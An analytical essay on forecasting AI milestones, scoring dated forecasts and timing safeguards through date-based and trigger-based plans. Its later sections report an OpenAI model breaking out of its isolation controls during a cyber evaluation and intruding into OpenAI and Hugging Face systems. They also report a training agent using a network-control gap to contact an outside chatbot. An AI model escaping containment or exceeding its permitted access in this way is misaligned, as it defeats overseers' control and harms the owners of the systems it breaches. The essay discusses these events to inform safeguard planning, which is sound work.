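The assumption that science continues undisturbed also changes what the answers mean, because it rules out most of the chance that a permanent obstacle, such as nuclear war, a civilisation-ending pandemic or economic collapse, prevents the milestone from ever arriving. It does not rule out the chance that the milestone is impossible.

Suppose a researcher sees a 6% chance that a catastrophe permanently ends AI research before the milestone is reached and, if no such catastrophe occurs, a 4% chance that the milestone is impossible. The overall chance that it never arrives is then 6% + 94% × 4%, or about 10%. If the question tells the researcher to assume that nothing disrupts research, the answer reflects only the 4%. That assumption also rules out temporary disruptions, so it makes the forecast dates earlier.

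It is unclear whether a worldwide ban on advanced AI would count as a "major negative disruption" to science, so some researchers may have allowed for one and others not. Lifland and colleagues more explicitly assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so their dates leave out a different set of delays. Comparing the two forecasts properly requires first adding back what each omits.

### Open ends and closing dates

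Metaculus forecasters give a whole probability distribution at once. Each forecaster sets the centre and width of a curve over a range of dates, and the site combines the curves. If the range has an open upper end, forecasters can also place probability after the last date, like the 1.7% beyond 2199 on the site's general AI question. They have little reason to think hard about that 1.7%, since nobody will score it for more than 170 years.

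When the range of possible dates is open-ended, any probability a forecaster gives to "never" makes the median later, because "never" counts as later than every date. Asking "if it happens, when?" excludes that probability. A range that ends at a fixed date also excludes any probability after that date. The table applies all three versions to the two forecasters whose curves nearly matched for the first ten years, one of whom gave "never" a 10% probability and the other 40%.

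| What the question asks | Median with a 10% never-share | Median with a 40% never-share |
|---|---|---|
| When will it arrive? (open end) | 14 years | 16 years |
| If it ever arrives, when? | 12 years | 7 years |
| If it arrives within 50 years, when? | 10 years | 7 years |

The forecaster who is more doubtful about the milestone appears to expect it slightly later than the other forecaster does in the first row and much earlier in the other two, although neither forecaster's beliefs change between rows. A reader who sees only "median: 7 years" cannot tell whether the forecaster is an enthusiast or thinks the milestone may well be impossible.

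### One per cent by 2030, three-quarters by 2100

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-run questions. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by certain years that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median answers.

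| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 answers) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts of all kinds (12–15 answers) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

The superforecasters would have seemed firm sceptics if asked only about 2030, and believers if asked only about 2100. They gave a probability of 74.8% by 2100, which with a constant hazard would imply about 13% by 2030 and 39% by 2050. Their answers instead imply a hazard that starts near 0.1% a year, averages 1.1% between 2030 and 2050, and then doubles. They disagreed with the experts more about when than about whether, since the experts' probabilities were 25 points higher for 2050 but only ten points higher for 2100.

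The same tournament shows how easily such numbers change. Another question asked for the date of an "advanced AI" that could pass four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. That leaves only 5% for after 2120 or never, whereas they had left 25% for no affirmation by 2100. Hadshar infers that they thought advanced AI was the easier standard to meet, which may account for most of the difference. But asking for a 95th percentile date also pushes people to keep "never" below 5%.

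In a follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% that AGI would arrive by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation. About 26% of them put the chance at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed or strongly agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", a deadline only two years later. Among experts, 36% put the chance at 50% or more and 61% agreed with the statement. People seem more willing to agree with a statement than to give it a probability of 50% or more.

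The tournament that produced these forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated the progress of the past 18 months. The 1% for 2030 is useful as an example of a belief about timing, but it should not guide anyone's planning now.

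### A question that asks for both beliefs

A better format is already partly in use. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May in which panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then gave the year this would happen, assuming it does. The survey defined AGI unusually precisely, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

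The median expert gave 80% for the first part, and 2039, 2050 and 2065 as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the second. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall curve of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their conditional median was 2047, which implies about a 40% chance by that year. Compared with the 2022 tournament, their probability of AGI this century has hardly changed, but their probability of AGI by mid-century has roughly doubled. This comparison is loose because the panels and definitions differ.

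The format still has two weaknesses. The missing 20% mixes arrival after 2100, no arrival at all, and a panel that cannot agree. And the panel might take years to recognise a system that already meets the definition, so its agreement may come later than the milestone. A fuller version would ask for:

1. The probability that a system ever passes a named test, with the pass mark, the cost limit and the people who run the test all fixed in advance.
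2. The dates by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, supposing that a system does pass.
3. Both answers again on the assumption that no war, ban or deliberate slowdown interferes.

The form should then convert the answers into probabilities for particular years and show them to the forecaster. If someone gives a 90% chance of eventual arrival, and 3, 12 and 56 years for the three dates, the implied chance of arrival is 9% within 3 years, 45% within 12 and 81% within 56. A forecaster who would have said 25% when asked directly about the next 12 years has to change one of the answers. AI Impacts gave each researcher only one format, to avoid confusion, so nobody in its survey had to reconcile conflicting answers from the two formats.

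## How accurate have dated forecasts been, and how should they be scored?

The 2022 tournament's forecasts of AGI by 2030 have four years left to run, but the outcomes of 38 shorter-run questions, out of 172 in total, are already known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews those 38. Hadshar explains that the tournament was meant to encourage both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

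Four of the resolved questions were about what AI systems could do. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual result.

| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
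| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off, though the experts' 43.5% for QuALITY is hardly an error. The errors are not independent, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that would have done badly on every row.

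The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The participants therefore did not underestimate new technology in general.

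Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

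In this tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks of the coming century, so the results were no help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust.

### Why early arrivals look like bad forecasts

The experts' median date for the olympiad gold was about five years too late, and the superforecasters' about ten. These errors make the forecasts look worse than they were, because an error in years can be measured only for milestones that have arrived.

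Suppose there are 100 milestones, and the correct forecast for each is an exponential distribution with a median of 10 years. The share that arrives within three years is

1 − 2^(−3/10) = 19%

After three years, a reviewer of perfect forecasts for 100 milestones finds that 19 have arrived, all at least seven years before their median forecast dates and 8.6 years before on average. The review leaves out the other 81 because they have no arrival date, so the reviewer wrongly concludes that the forecast dates were far too late.

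The error in years would look the same if the forecasts had been too early. If the true median was 20 years, about ten milestones would arrive in the first three years, each still at least seven years before the forecast median of 10 years. The number of arrivals distinguishes the cases. A forecaster with a median of 10 years should expect 19 arrivals in that time, so ten would suggest that the forecasts were too early and 40 that they were too late.

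For a single milestone, the corresponding figure is the probability the forecast gave to its arriving that soon. With a constant hazard, the two groups' median dates for olympiad gold would have implied roughly a 22% and a 14% chance of it by July 2025, but the forecasters gave 8.6% and 2.3%. They put too little probability on early arrival, which was a bigger mistake than placing their medians some years after the event.

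A 2022 Metaculus question about when AI would win gold at the international programming olympiad is a milder case. The question resolved on 3 February 2025, while the median date from 42 forecasters was 28 November of that year. The middle half of their forecast began on 1 March, so the event came just before that range. If forecasts are well calibrated, this should happen a quarter of the time.

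### Questions about levels

A question such as "What will the best AI score on this test on 31 December?" has an answer on that day whether progress has been fast or slow. All questions with the same date resolve together, so a reviewer who waits until then sees both the overestimates and the underestimates.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

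| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
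| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with two almost exact, one too high and two too low. The forecasts about the wider world were much worse. Forecasters started from an outdated revenue figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a current figure and the fastest growth they commonly assumed, they would have predicted only about $19 billion.

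The survey's organisers recruited this unusual group of forecasters mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and they forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who expected this later. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that AI with high scores is far from replacing workers, so a year of good benchmark forecasts is little evidence of whose AGI date is right.

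In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what several groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated that progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and events they had promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
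| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

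Todd had expected more progress on both tests than most other forecasters on the panel. The 32% was forecast for the end of 2026, but AI passed it a year early. Todd gives two reasons for such misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and many of the forecasts assumed a rate between the older, slower trend and the new one. Todd had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of two points, when on a steady logarithmic trend it is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%.

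Scoring December forecasts in October brings back part of the selection problem, because results can already show that a forecast was too low but not yet that it was too high. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may still turn out too high. Scoring early hardly matters for FrontierMath, because correcting for it could not close the gap between 32% and 94%.

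The most striking miss in Todd's review is a forecast of a date. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, released in November, settled another. Calling the forecast 28 years too late exaggerates the error, for the reason given above. But even with a constant hazard, a 2054 median implies only a 4% chance of a solution that early, and the benchmark scores show that mathematics was moving much faster than forecasters expected.

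Forecasters have also expected too much of AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The median forecast was that 12% of those with only the internet would complete all three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. This was one trial of mid-2025 models, but it fits a pattern in which people underestimate AI's test scores and can easily overestimate how much it helps in practice.

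### A score that counts what has not happened

Questions about dates remain necessary, since a safety team may need to know when an ability will arrive rather than what a test score will be next December. The way to score them fairly is to give every forecast a score at the time of review, including forecasts of milestones that have not arrived:

- if the milestone arrived at time t, the score is ln f(t), the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to that date;
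- if it has not arrived by time t, the score is ln S(t), the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to waiting at least this long.

Higher scores are better. The second line is how survival analysis treats censored cases.

Suppose two forecasters, Slow and Fast, predict when the same ten milestones will arrive. Both use an exponential distribution for each milestone, with a median of 10 years for Slow and 3 years for Fast. After three years, two milestones have arrived, one at the end of the first year and one at the end of the second.

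| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival after one year | −2.74 | −1.70 |
| Arrival after two years | −2.81 | −1.93 |
| Each of the eight still to come | −0.21 | −0.69 |
| Total | −7.21 | −9.17 |

Fast did much better on the two milestones that have arrived. Fast's medians were off by two years and one year, and Slow's by nine and eight. But Slow does better overall when the eight milestones that haven't arrived are included, because Fast expected five arrivals by now and Slow expected about two. Slow's total score is better by 1.96, and e^1.96 is about 7, so the actual outcomes were about seven times as probable under Slow's forecasts as under Fast's. If four milestones had arrived by now at similar times, Fast would have been ahead.

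The link between S(t) and the hazard explains why the rule works. Each year of waiting costs a forecaster the hazard they claimed for that year, and an arrival adds the logarithm of the hazard they claimed for that moment. Claiming a high hazard pays off if the milestone comes and costs more for every year that it doesn't. For a single year with a true chance p, a forecaster who reports q can expect a score of

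p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is zero where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which means q = p. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score in every year by reporting the probability they believe, and a forecast of an arrival time is a series of these yearly probabilities.

The rule needs no special treatment for "never", because S(t) already includes the probability that the milestone never arrives. But during the first ten years, it would give nearly the same scores to the two forecasters described earlier, who put 10% and 40% on "never", because their curves nearly match over that period.

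If people know only that the milestone arrived between two dates, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to that interval. Forecasts published only as percentiles should be scored the same way, using the same calendar dates for every forecaster. If a reviewer instead used the intervals between each forecaster's own quartiles, the interval containing the arrival would always have a probability of 25%, whether it lasted a month or a century.

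Under a logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave a milestone no chance of arriving this year scores minus infinity if it does arrive. That is a good reason to leave a little probability on every date, though some reviewers will prefer a rule with smaller penalties. Parry and colleagues used S-scores, which reward percentile forecasts for being accurate and informative.

A single outcome can also favour one side much more strongly than the opposite outcome would favour the other. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and its AI experts gave 9%, though there were only five of them. If he does, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome only 1.09 times the probability the experts did. Sceptics about early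 dates therefore need many years without an arrival, or many questions, to offset one early arrival.

Questions that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. The factor of seven in the worked example assumes that the ten milestones were independent. If all ten depended on the same advance, they would be closer to one test than to ten.

### When the question and the milestone come apart

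The score also depends on what counts as arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute asked an expert panel for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes it as solved, which takes at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives 2% for 2027, mainly because of this rule, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The panel's medians for 2030 were about 20%.

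AI reached the mathematical milestone in 2026, but the Clay Institute cannot recognise a solution before September 2028, so Mayland's 2% forecast will get an almost perfect score. He deserves it for reading the rules, which most people don't do, but the score doesn't measure how well he foresaw AI's mathematical ability. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off", though it would be a good forecast under the Clay Institute's rule.

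The opposite mistake is to count a milestone too soon, for example by treating parity with superforecasters as beating them. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on forecasting questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a February 2026 survey about when AI would beat superforecasters. Later that year, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described the results as more consistent with equal accuracy than with AI being better. Until AI does beat superforecasters, each forecast of the date should be scored as the logarithm of its S(t).

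### The record of older technology forecasts

AI benchmarks are only a few years old, so evidence about forecasts made decades ahead has to come from other technologies, and that evidence seems to conflict. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that only two of nine attributes, the forecasting method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They counted 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead as successful, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported an average accuracy of 76% for forecasts 20–30 years ahead.

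Most of the gap comes from what each study counted as a success. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year, so an event predicted for ten years ahead had to occur between years 7 and 13. Kott and Perconti collected statements that a technology would exist by 2020 and scored only whether it did, so a technology that appeared in 2001 counted as much as one that appeared in 2019.

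Even a forecaster whose probability curve is exactly right can fail the first test most of the time. Suppose the curve has a median of ten years and the forecaster names that as the date. With a constant hazard, the event arrives between years 7 and 13 only 21% of the time. With a hazard that rises in proportion to time, the figure is 40%. A success rate of 14% or 38% is therefore not far from what a well-informed forecaster could achieve by naming one year. The drop in success rate at longer horizons is more informative. The window grows in proportion to the horizon, so the success rate would stay the same if the probability curve simply stretched with the horizon. The drop means that either long-range dates had larger errors relative to their horizons, or more of the events never happened.

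The second test is more lenient than it looks. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements from five 1990s sources, including a military adventure novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists assess them. A technology counted if it had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use even experimentally, and the assessors could give partial credit. Before scoring, Kott and Perconti turned hedged statements, such as "it is possible, if research succeeds", into plain assertions, so the results can't be used to check whether the forecasters were too confident or not confident enough. They also did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, which they regard as a serious gap.

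Computing was easier to forecast in both kinds of study. In Kott and Perconti's data, accuracy was 87% for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 about the rest of the century. About 80% of those on computers and communication came true, but no more than half did in any other field. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why from their data.

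Albright suggests that the computing forecasts scored well because steady trends in the price and power of computers were already visible in 1967. That is encouraging for anyone who extrapolates AI trends. But a forecast that something will happen "by the year 2000" counts as correct even if it happens much earlier, which is more likely in a fast-moving field. The forecasters could therefore have underestimated the speed of computing, as others recently did with AI, and still scored well.

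In a larger study for Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) set out to check at least 400 old forecasts and test whether accuracy depended on method, time frame or subject. Open Philanthropy found the results difficult to learn from, partly because of limitations that also affected earlier studies. The remedy has to come from today's forecasters, who can write down a milestone, a test for whether it has been met, and a full probability distribution over arrival dates while the outcome is still unknown.

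### AI predictions that came too early

Some well-known AI predictions have missed their dates. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, had settled five of its 12 predictions and marked four as missed. One was the prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The other three were predictions for 2025. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce. The prediction that came true was the olympiad gold medal.

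Here the selection works in the other direction. A prediction that something will happen by 2025 can fail in 2026, while one that it will happen by 2035 stays open for another nine years. The first misses on any such list therefore come from people who named the earliest dates. The site also chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful.

Four misses out of five is a worse record if the speakers were confident. If each speaker had meant a 90% chance, and the five forecasts were independent, the probability of four or more misses would be about 1 in 2,000. If each had meant 40%, it would be about 1 in 3. None of the five entries includes a probability, so a reader cannot tell whether a forecaster was overconfident or was describing a serious possibility.

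On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel that run to 2050. To make them harder to forget, Brooks (2019) began a yearly assessment in *Predictions Scorecard* and promised to leave the original post unedited. A yearly assessment is also a good time to score the predictions that are still open.

The *AI 2027* scenario is the most detailed of the forecasts that predicted progress too early. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast, and in July they raised this to about 75% based on preliminary figures. The estimate depends on how the results are combined, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company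 would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's figures.

At 75% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, an event that the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take 16 months. That is a third longer than predicted, so the forecast would narrowly fail the test that Fye and colleagues used. Todd nevertheless counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

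## How early must safeguards be ready when the date is uncertain?

A safeguard, such as a monitoring system or a secure data centre, is on time only if it is ready before the capability it guards against. Neither date is certain, so readiness is a race between two arrival times. Suppose both have constant hazards, with a median of five years for the capability and three for the safeguard. A constant hazard equals ln 2 divided by the median, so the chance that the capability comes first is

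(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/3) = 37.5%

The safeguard's median is two years earlier, but it still loses more than a third of the time.

Many safeguards have a more predictable schedule. A safeguard's lead time is how long it takes to prepare, counted from the decision to start. If the lead time is exactly three years and work starts today, the safeguard will be late if the capability arrives within three years. The probability of that is 1 − 2^(−3/5), or 34%.

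Replacing a constant hazard with a fixed schedule lowers the probability that the safeguard is late only from 37.5% to 34%, but it greatly shortens the time people are unprotected when the safeguard is late. That time averages 1.6 years with the fixed schedule and 4.3 years with the constant hazard, because under a constant hazard the work already done brings completion no closer.

The chance that a safeguard is late also depends on the shape of the capability forecast. If the median stays at five years but the hazard rises over time (a Weibull distribution with k = 2), the three-year safeguard has a 22% chance of being late, compared with 42% if the hazard falls (k = 0.5). For a one-year safeguard, the chances are 3% and 27%, so two forecasters with the same median can disagree about the risk by a factor of nine or more.

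These calculations treat the two dates as independent. If faster AI progress shortened both waits proportionally, the order of arrival would not change. AI may well help people write monitoring software proportionally faster, but it is less likely to help them pass a law or put up a building faster. Safeguards that depend on institutions are therefore the most likely to fall behind when progress accelerates.

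### Working back to a start date

A planner can turn the calculation round by choosing a tolerated risk, r, that the capability arrives first. With a lead time of L, the safeguard has to be ready by the date on which the cumulative probability F reaches r, so

latest start = (date when F reaches r) − L

The table applies this to a safeguard that takes three years to prepare, with a tolerated risk of 10%. The last two rows show the forecasters from earlier sections whose curves nearly match for ten years.

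| Forecast for the capability | Chance reaches 1% | Chance reaches 10% | Median | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1 month | 0.8 years | 5 years | 2.2 years ago |
| Rising hazard (k = 2) | 7 months | 1.9 years | 5 years | 1.1 years ago |
| Constant hazard | 3 months | 3.0 years | 20 years | Now |
| Lognormal, 10% never-share | 9 months | 2.8 years | 14 years | 3 months ago |
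| Lognormal, 40% never-share | 13 months | 3.0 years | 16 years | Now |

Someone whose median is 20 years away still has to start today. The start date depends only on the early part of the curve, so the median, which is not in the formula, matters only if it changes that part. The last two forecasters put the chance that the capability never arrives at 10% and 40%, but they should start within about three months of each other.

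In August 2026, three forecasters estimated when the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers, would arrive. They disagreed most about late dates, but their 10th percentiles were close together, at January 2027, January 2027 and June 2027. If planners accept a 10% risk that the AI arrives before a safeguard is ready, work on a safeguard that takes a year to prepare would have had to start by January 2026 under two of the forecasts and by June 2026 under the third. Planning from the medians would have given start dates from November 2026 to January 2029.

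Uncertainty about the lead time calls for a much earlier start. In the first row of the table, a fixed three-year schedule needs a head start of 2.2 years. If the safeguard instead has a constant hazard and a three-year median, the head start w has to satisfy

37.5% × 2^(−w/3) = 10%

which gives 5.7 years. The first factor is the chance of losing the race if the safeguard is still unfinished today, and the second is the chance that it is unfinished.

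People also find the early tail the hardest part of a forecast to get right. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put far too little probability on an early olympiad gold medal. A planner who has only such forecasts might reasonably double the near-term probabilities before choosing a date. For the constant hazard with a 20-year median, that would move the date of 10% risk from 3.0 years away to about 1.5.

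### Plans tied to dates and plans tied to triggers

A date-based plan starts on a set date. It needs no test of what AI can do, but it depends on the early tail of a forecast, and it spends money on schedule even if the capability turns out to be decades away. A trigger-based plan starts when measurements suggest that the capability is near. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* calls this approach "responsible capability scaling". A company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each one, and prepares to pause if the protections are not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds similar features in companies' policies, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and efforts to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

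A trigger works only if

warning > detection delay + lead time

The warning period starts when a model first passes the threshold and ends when the dangerous capability arrives. The detection delay is how long the company takes to learn that a model has passed the threshold.

Suppose a company sets its threshold two doublings below the dangerous level on some measure of ability, and needs five months to prepare its safeguard. If ability doubles every seven months, the company has 14 months of warning, which leaves nine months for detection. Testing every three months allows three tests in that time. If each test independently has an 80% chance of detecting the ability, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the plan works about 99% of the time.

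If ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons recently have, the warning shrinks to 7.2 months and the time for detection to 2.2 months. A quarterly test falls in that period only 73% of the time, and the company's unchanged plan, which was almost certain to have the safeguard ready at the slower pace, now works only 59% of the time. Testing every month would bring the plan's chance of working back to 97%.

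More frequent tests help only if their errors are independent. If a test misses an ability because the testers gave the model the wrong tools or did not know how to prompt it, next month's test will probably miss it for the same reason. That is why policies include full elicitation as well as a testing timetable.

A company can also set its threshold further below the dangerous level of capability, which gives more warning but causes more false alarms. Each extra doubling between the threshold and that level adds 3.6 months of warning at the recent pace.

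Legal duties require less frequent reviews than the monthly tests in this example. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its obligations in California and the EU, applies to models it has deployed externally and to some internal uses. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits under EU rules to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if a model's capabilities change. An ability that doubles every 3.6 months more than triples in six, so the commitment to revise reports when capabilities change matters more than the six-month review.

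### A threshold that OpenAI reached

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches "High". It must also have them while developing a model that reaches "Critical", even if it never plans to release that model.

Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reported that by 7 August 2026, OpenAI had said it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities, the higher threshold, in its upcoming model Astra. The company was also pausing some work. Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out is more cautious than waiting for proof, and it shortens the detection delay. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, and on 1 September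 its *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. Given suitable tools and access, the model could discover new flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

The confirmation came 25 days after the first public warning. The actual warning time may have been shorter, because OpenAI spent those days gathering evidence about a model that may already have had the ability. A safeguard that takes several months to prepare could not have been ready in time if work on it had started on 7 August.

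The month before, in July, another OpenAI model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. It broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This account comes from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The model was a research system that OpenAI did not plan to release. The harm therefore came during a test meant to measure the danger, before the company had announced that any model might be Critical.

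This supports the objection that triggers come too late. A test can detect an ability only in a model that already has it, and by then the model is running on someone's computers. The rules may also be out of date by the time they apply. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

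A trigger can set off a pause as well as a safeguard. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run. A pause gives a company more time to finish a safeguard, because its own models stop gaining abilities in the meantime. It doesn't remove the danger from a model that already exists or stop other developers from continuing.

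It is better to divide the safeguard, so that a company starts the slow parts by a set date and leaves only fast steps to the trigger. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) similarly recommends that developers do risk-management work before the final training run, when it is less of a burden. OpenAI's recent changes show how much early work can shorten the last step. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since described a central control system that takes time to build but halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

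OpenAI's new monitoring also uses about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company that adopts such monitoring years too early uses that extra computing power for years before it needs to. This is a reason to build the system by a set date but switch on its most compute-intensive parts only when a trigger is met.

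OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a third kind of plan, in which the company's own decisions set the timing. The plan divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. The model and its safeguards must pass a review before each move to the next stage, and if the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold release. The later stages require no forecast or early warning, because the model cannot reach them until the review is complete. Moving to internal use greatly increases risk, as 日本時事新聞 explains, because the model gains access to the internet, staff messages and source code.

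The weak point is the research stage, where a capability can appear during training. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage, so it depends on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, would extend the reviews into this stage by requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star", so the present documents fall short of full safety cases.

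The deadline is later for safeguards outside the company. Hospitals and banks need to fix their software before attackers have the capability, which may be some time after one laboratory has it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the time in between a "defender's window". The confirmation of 1 September was a useful trigger for these defenders, even though it came too late to give OpenAI much warning.

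### When danger continues after arrival

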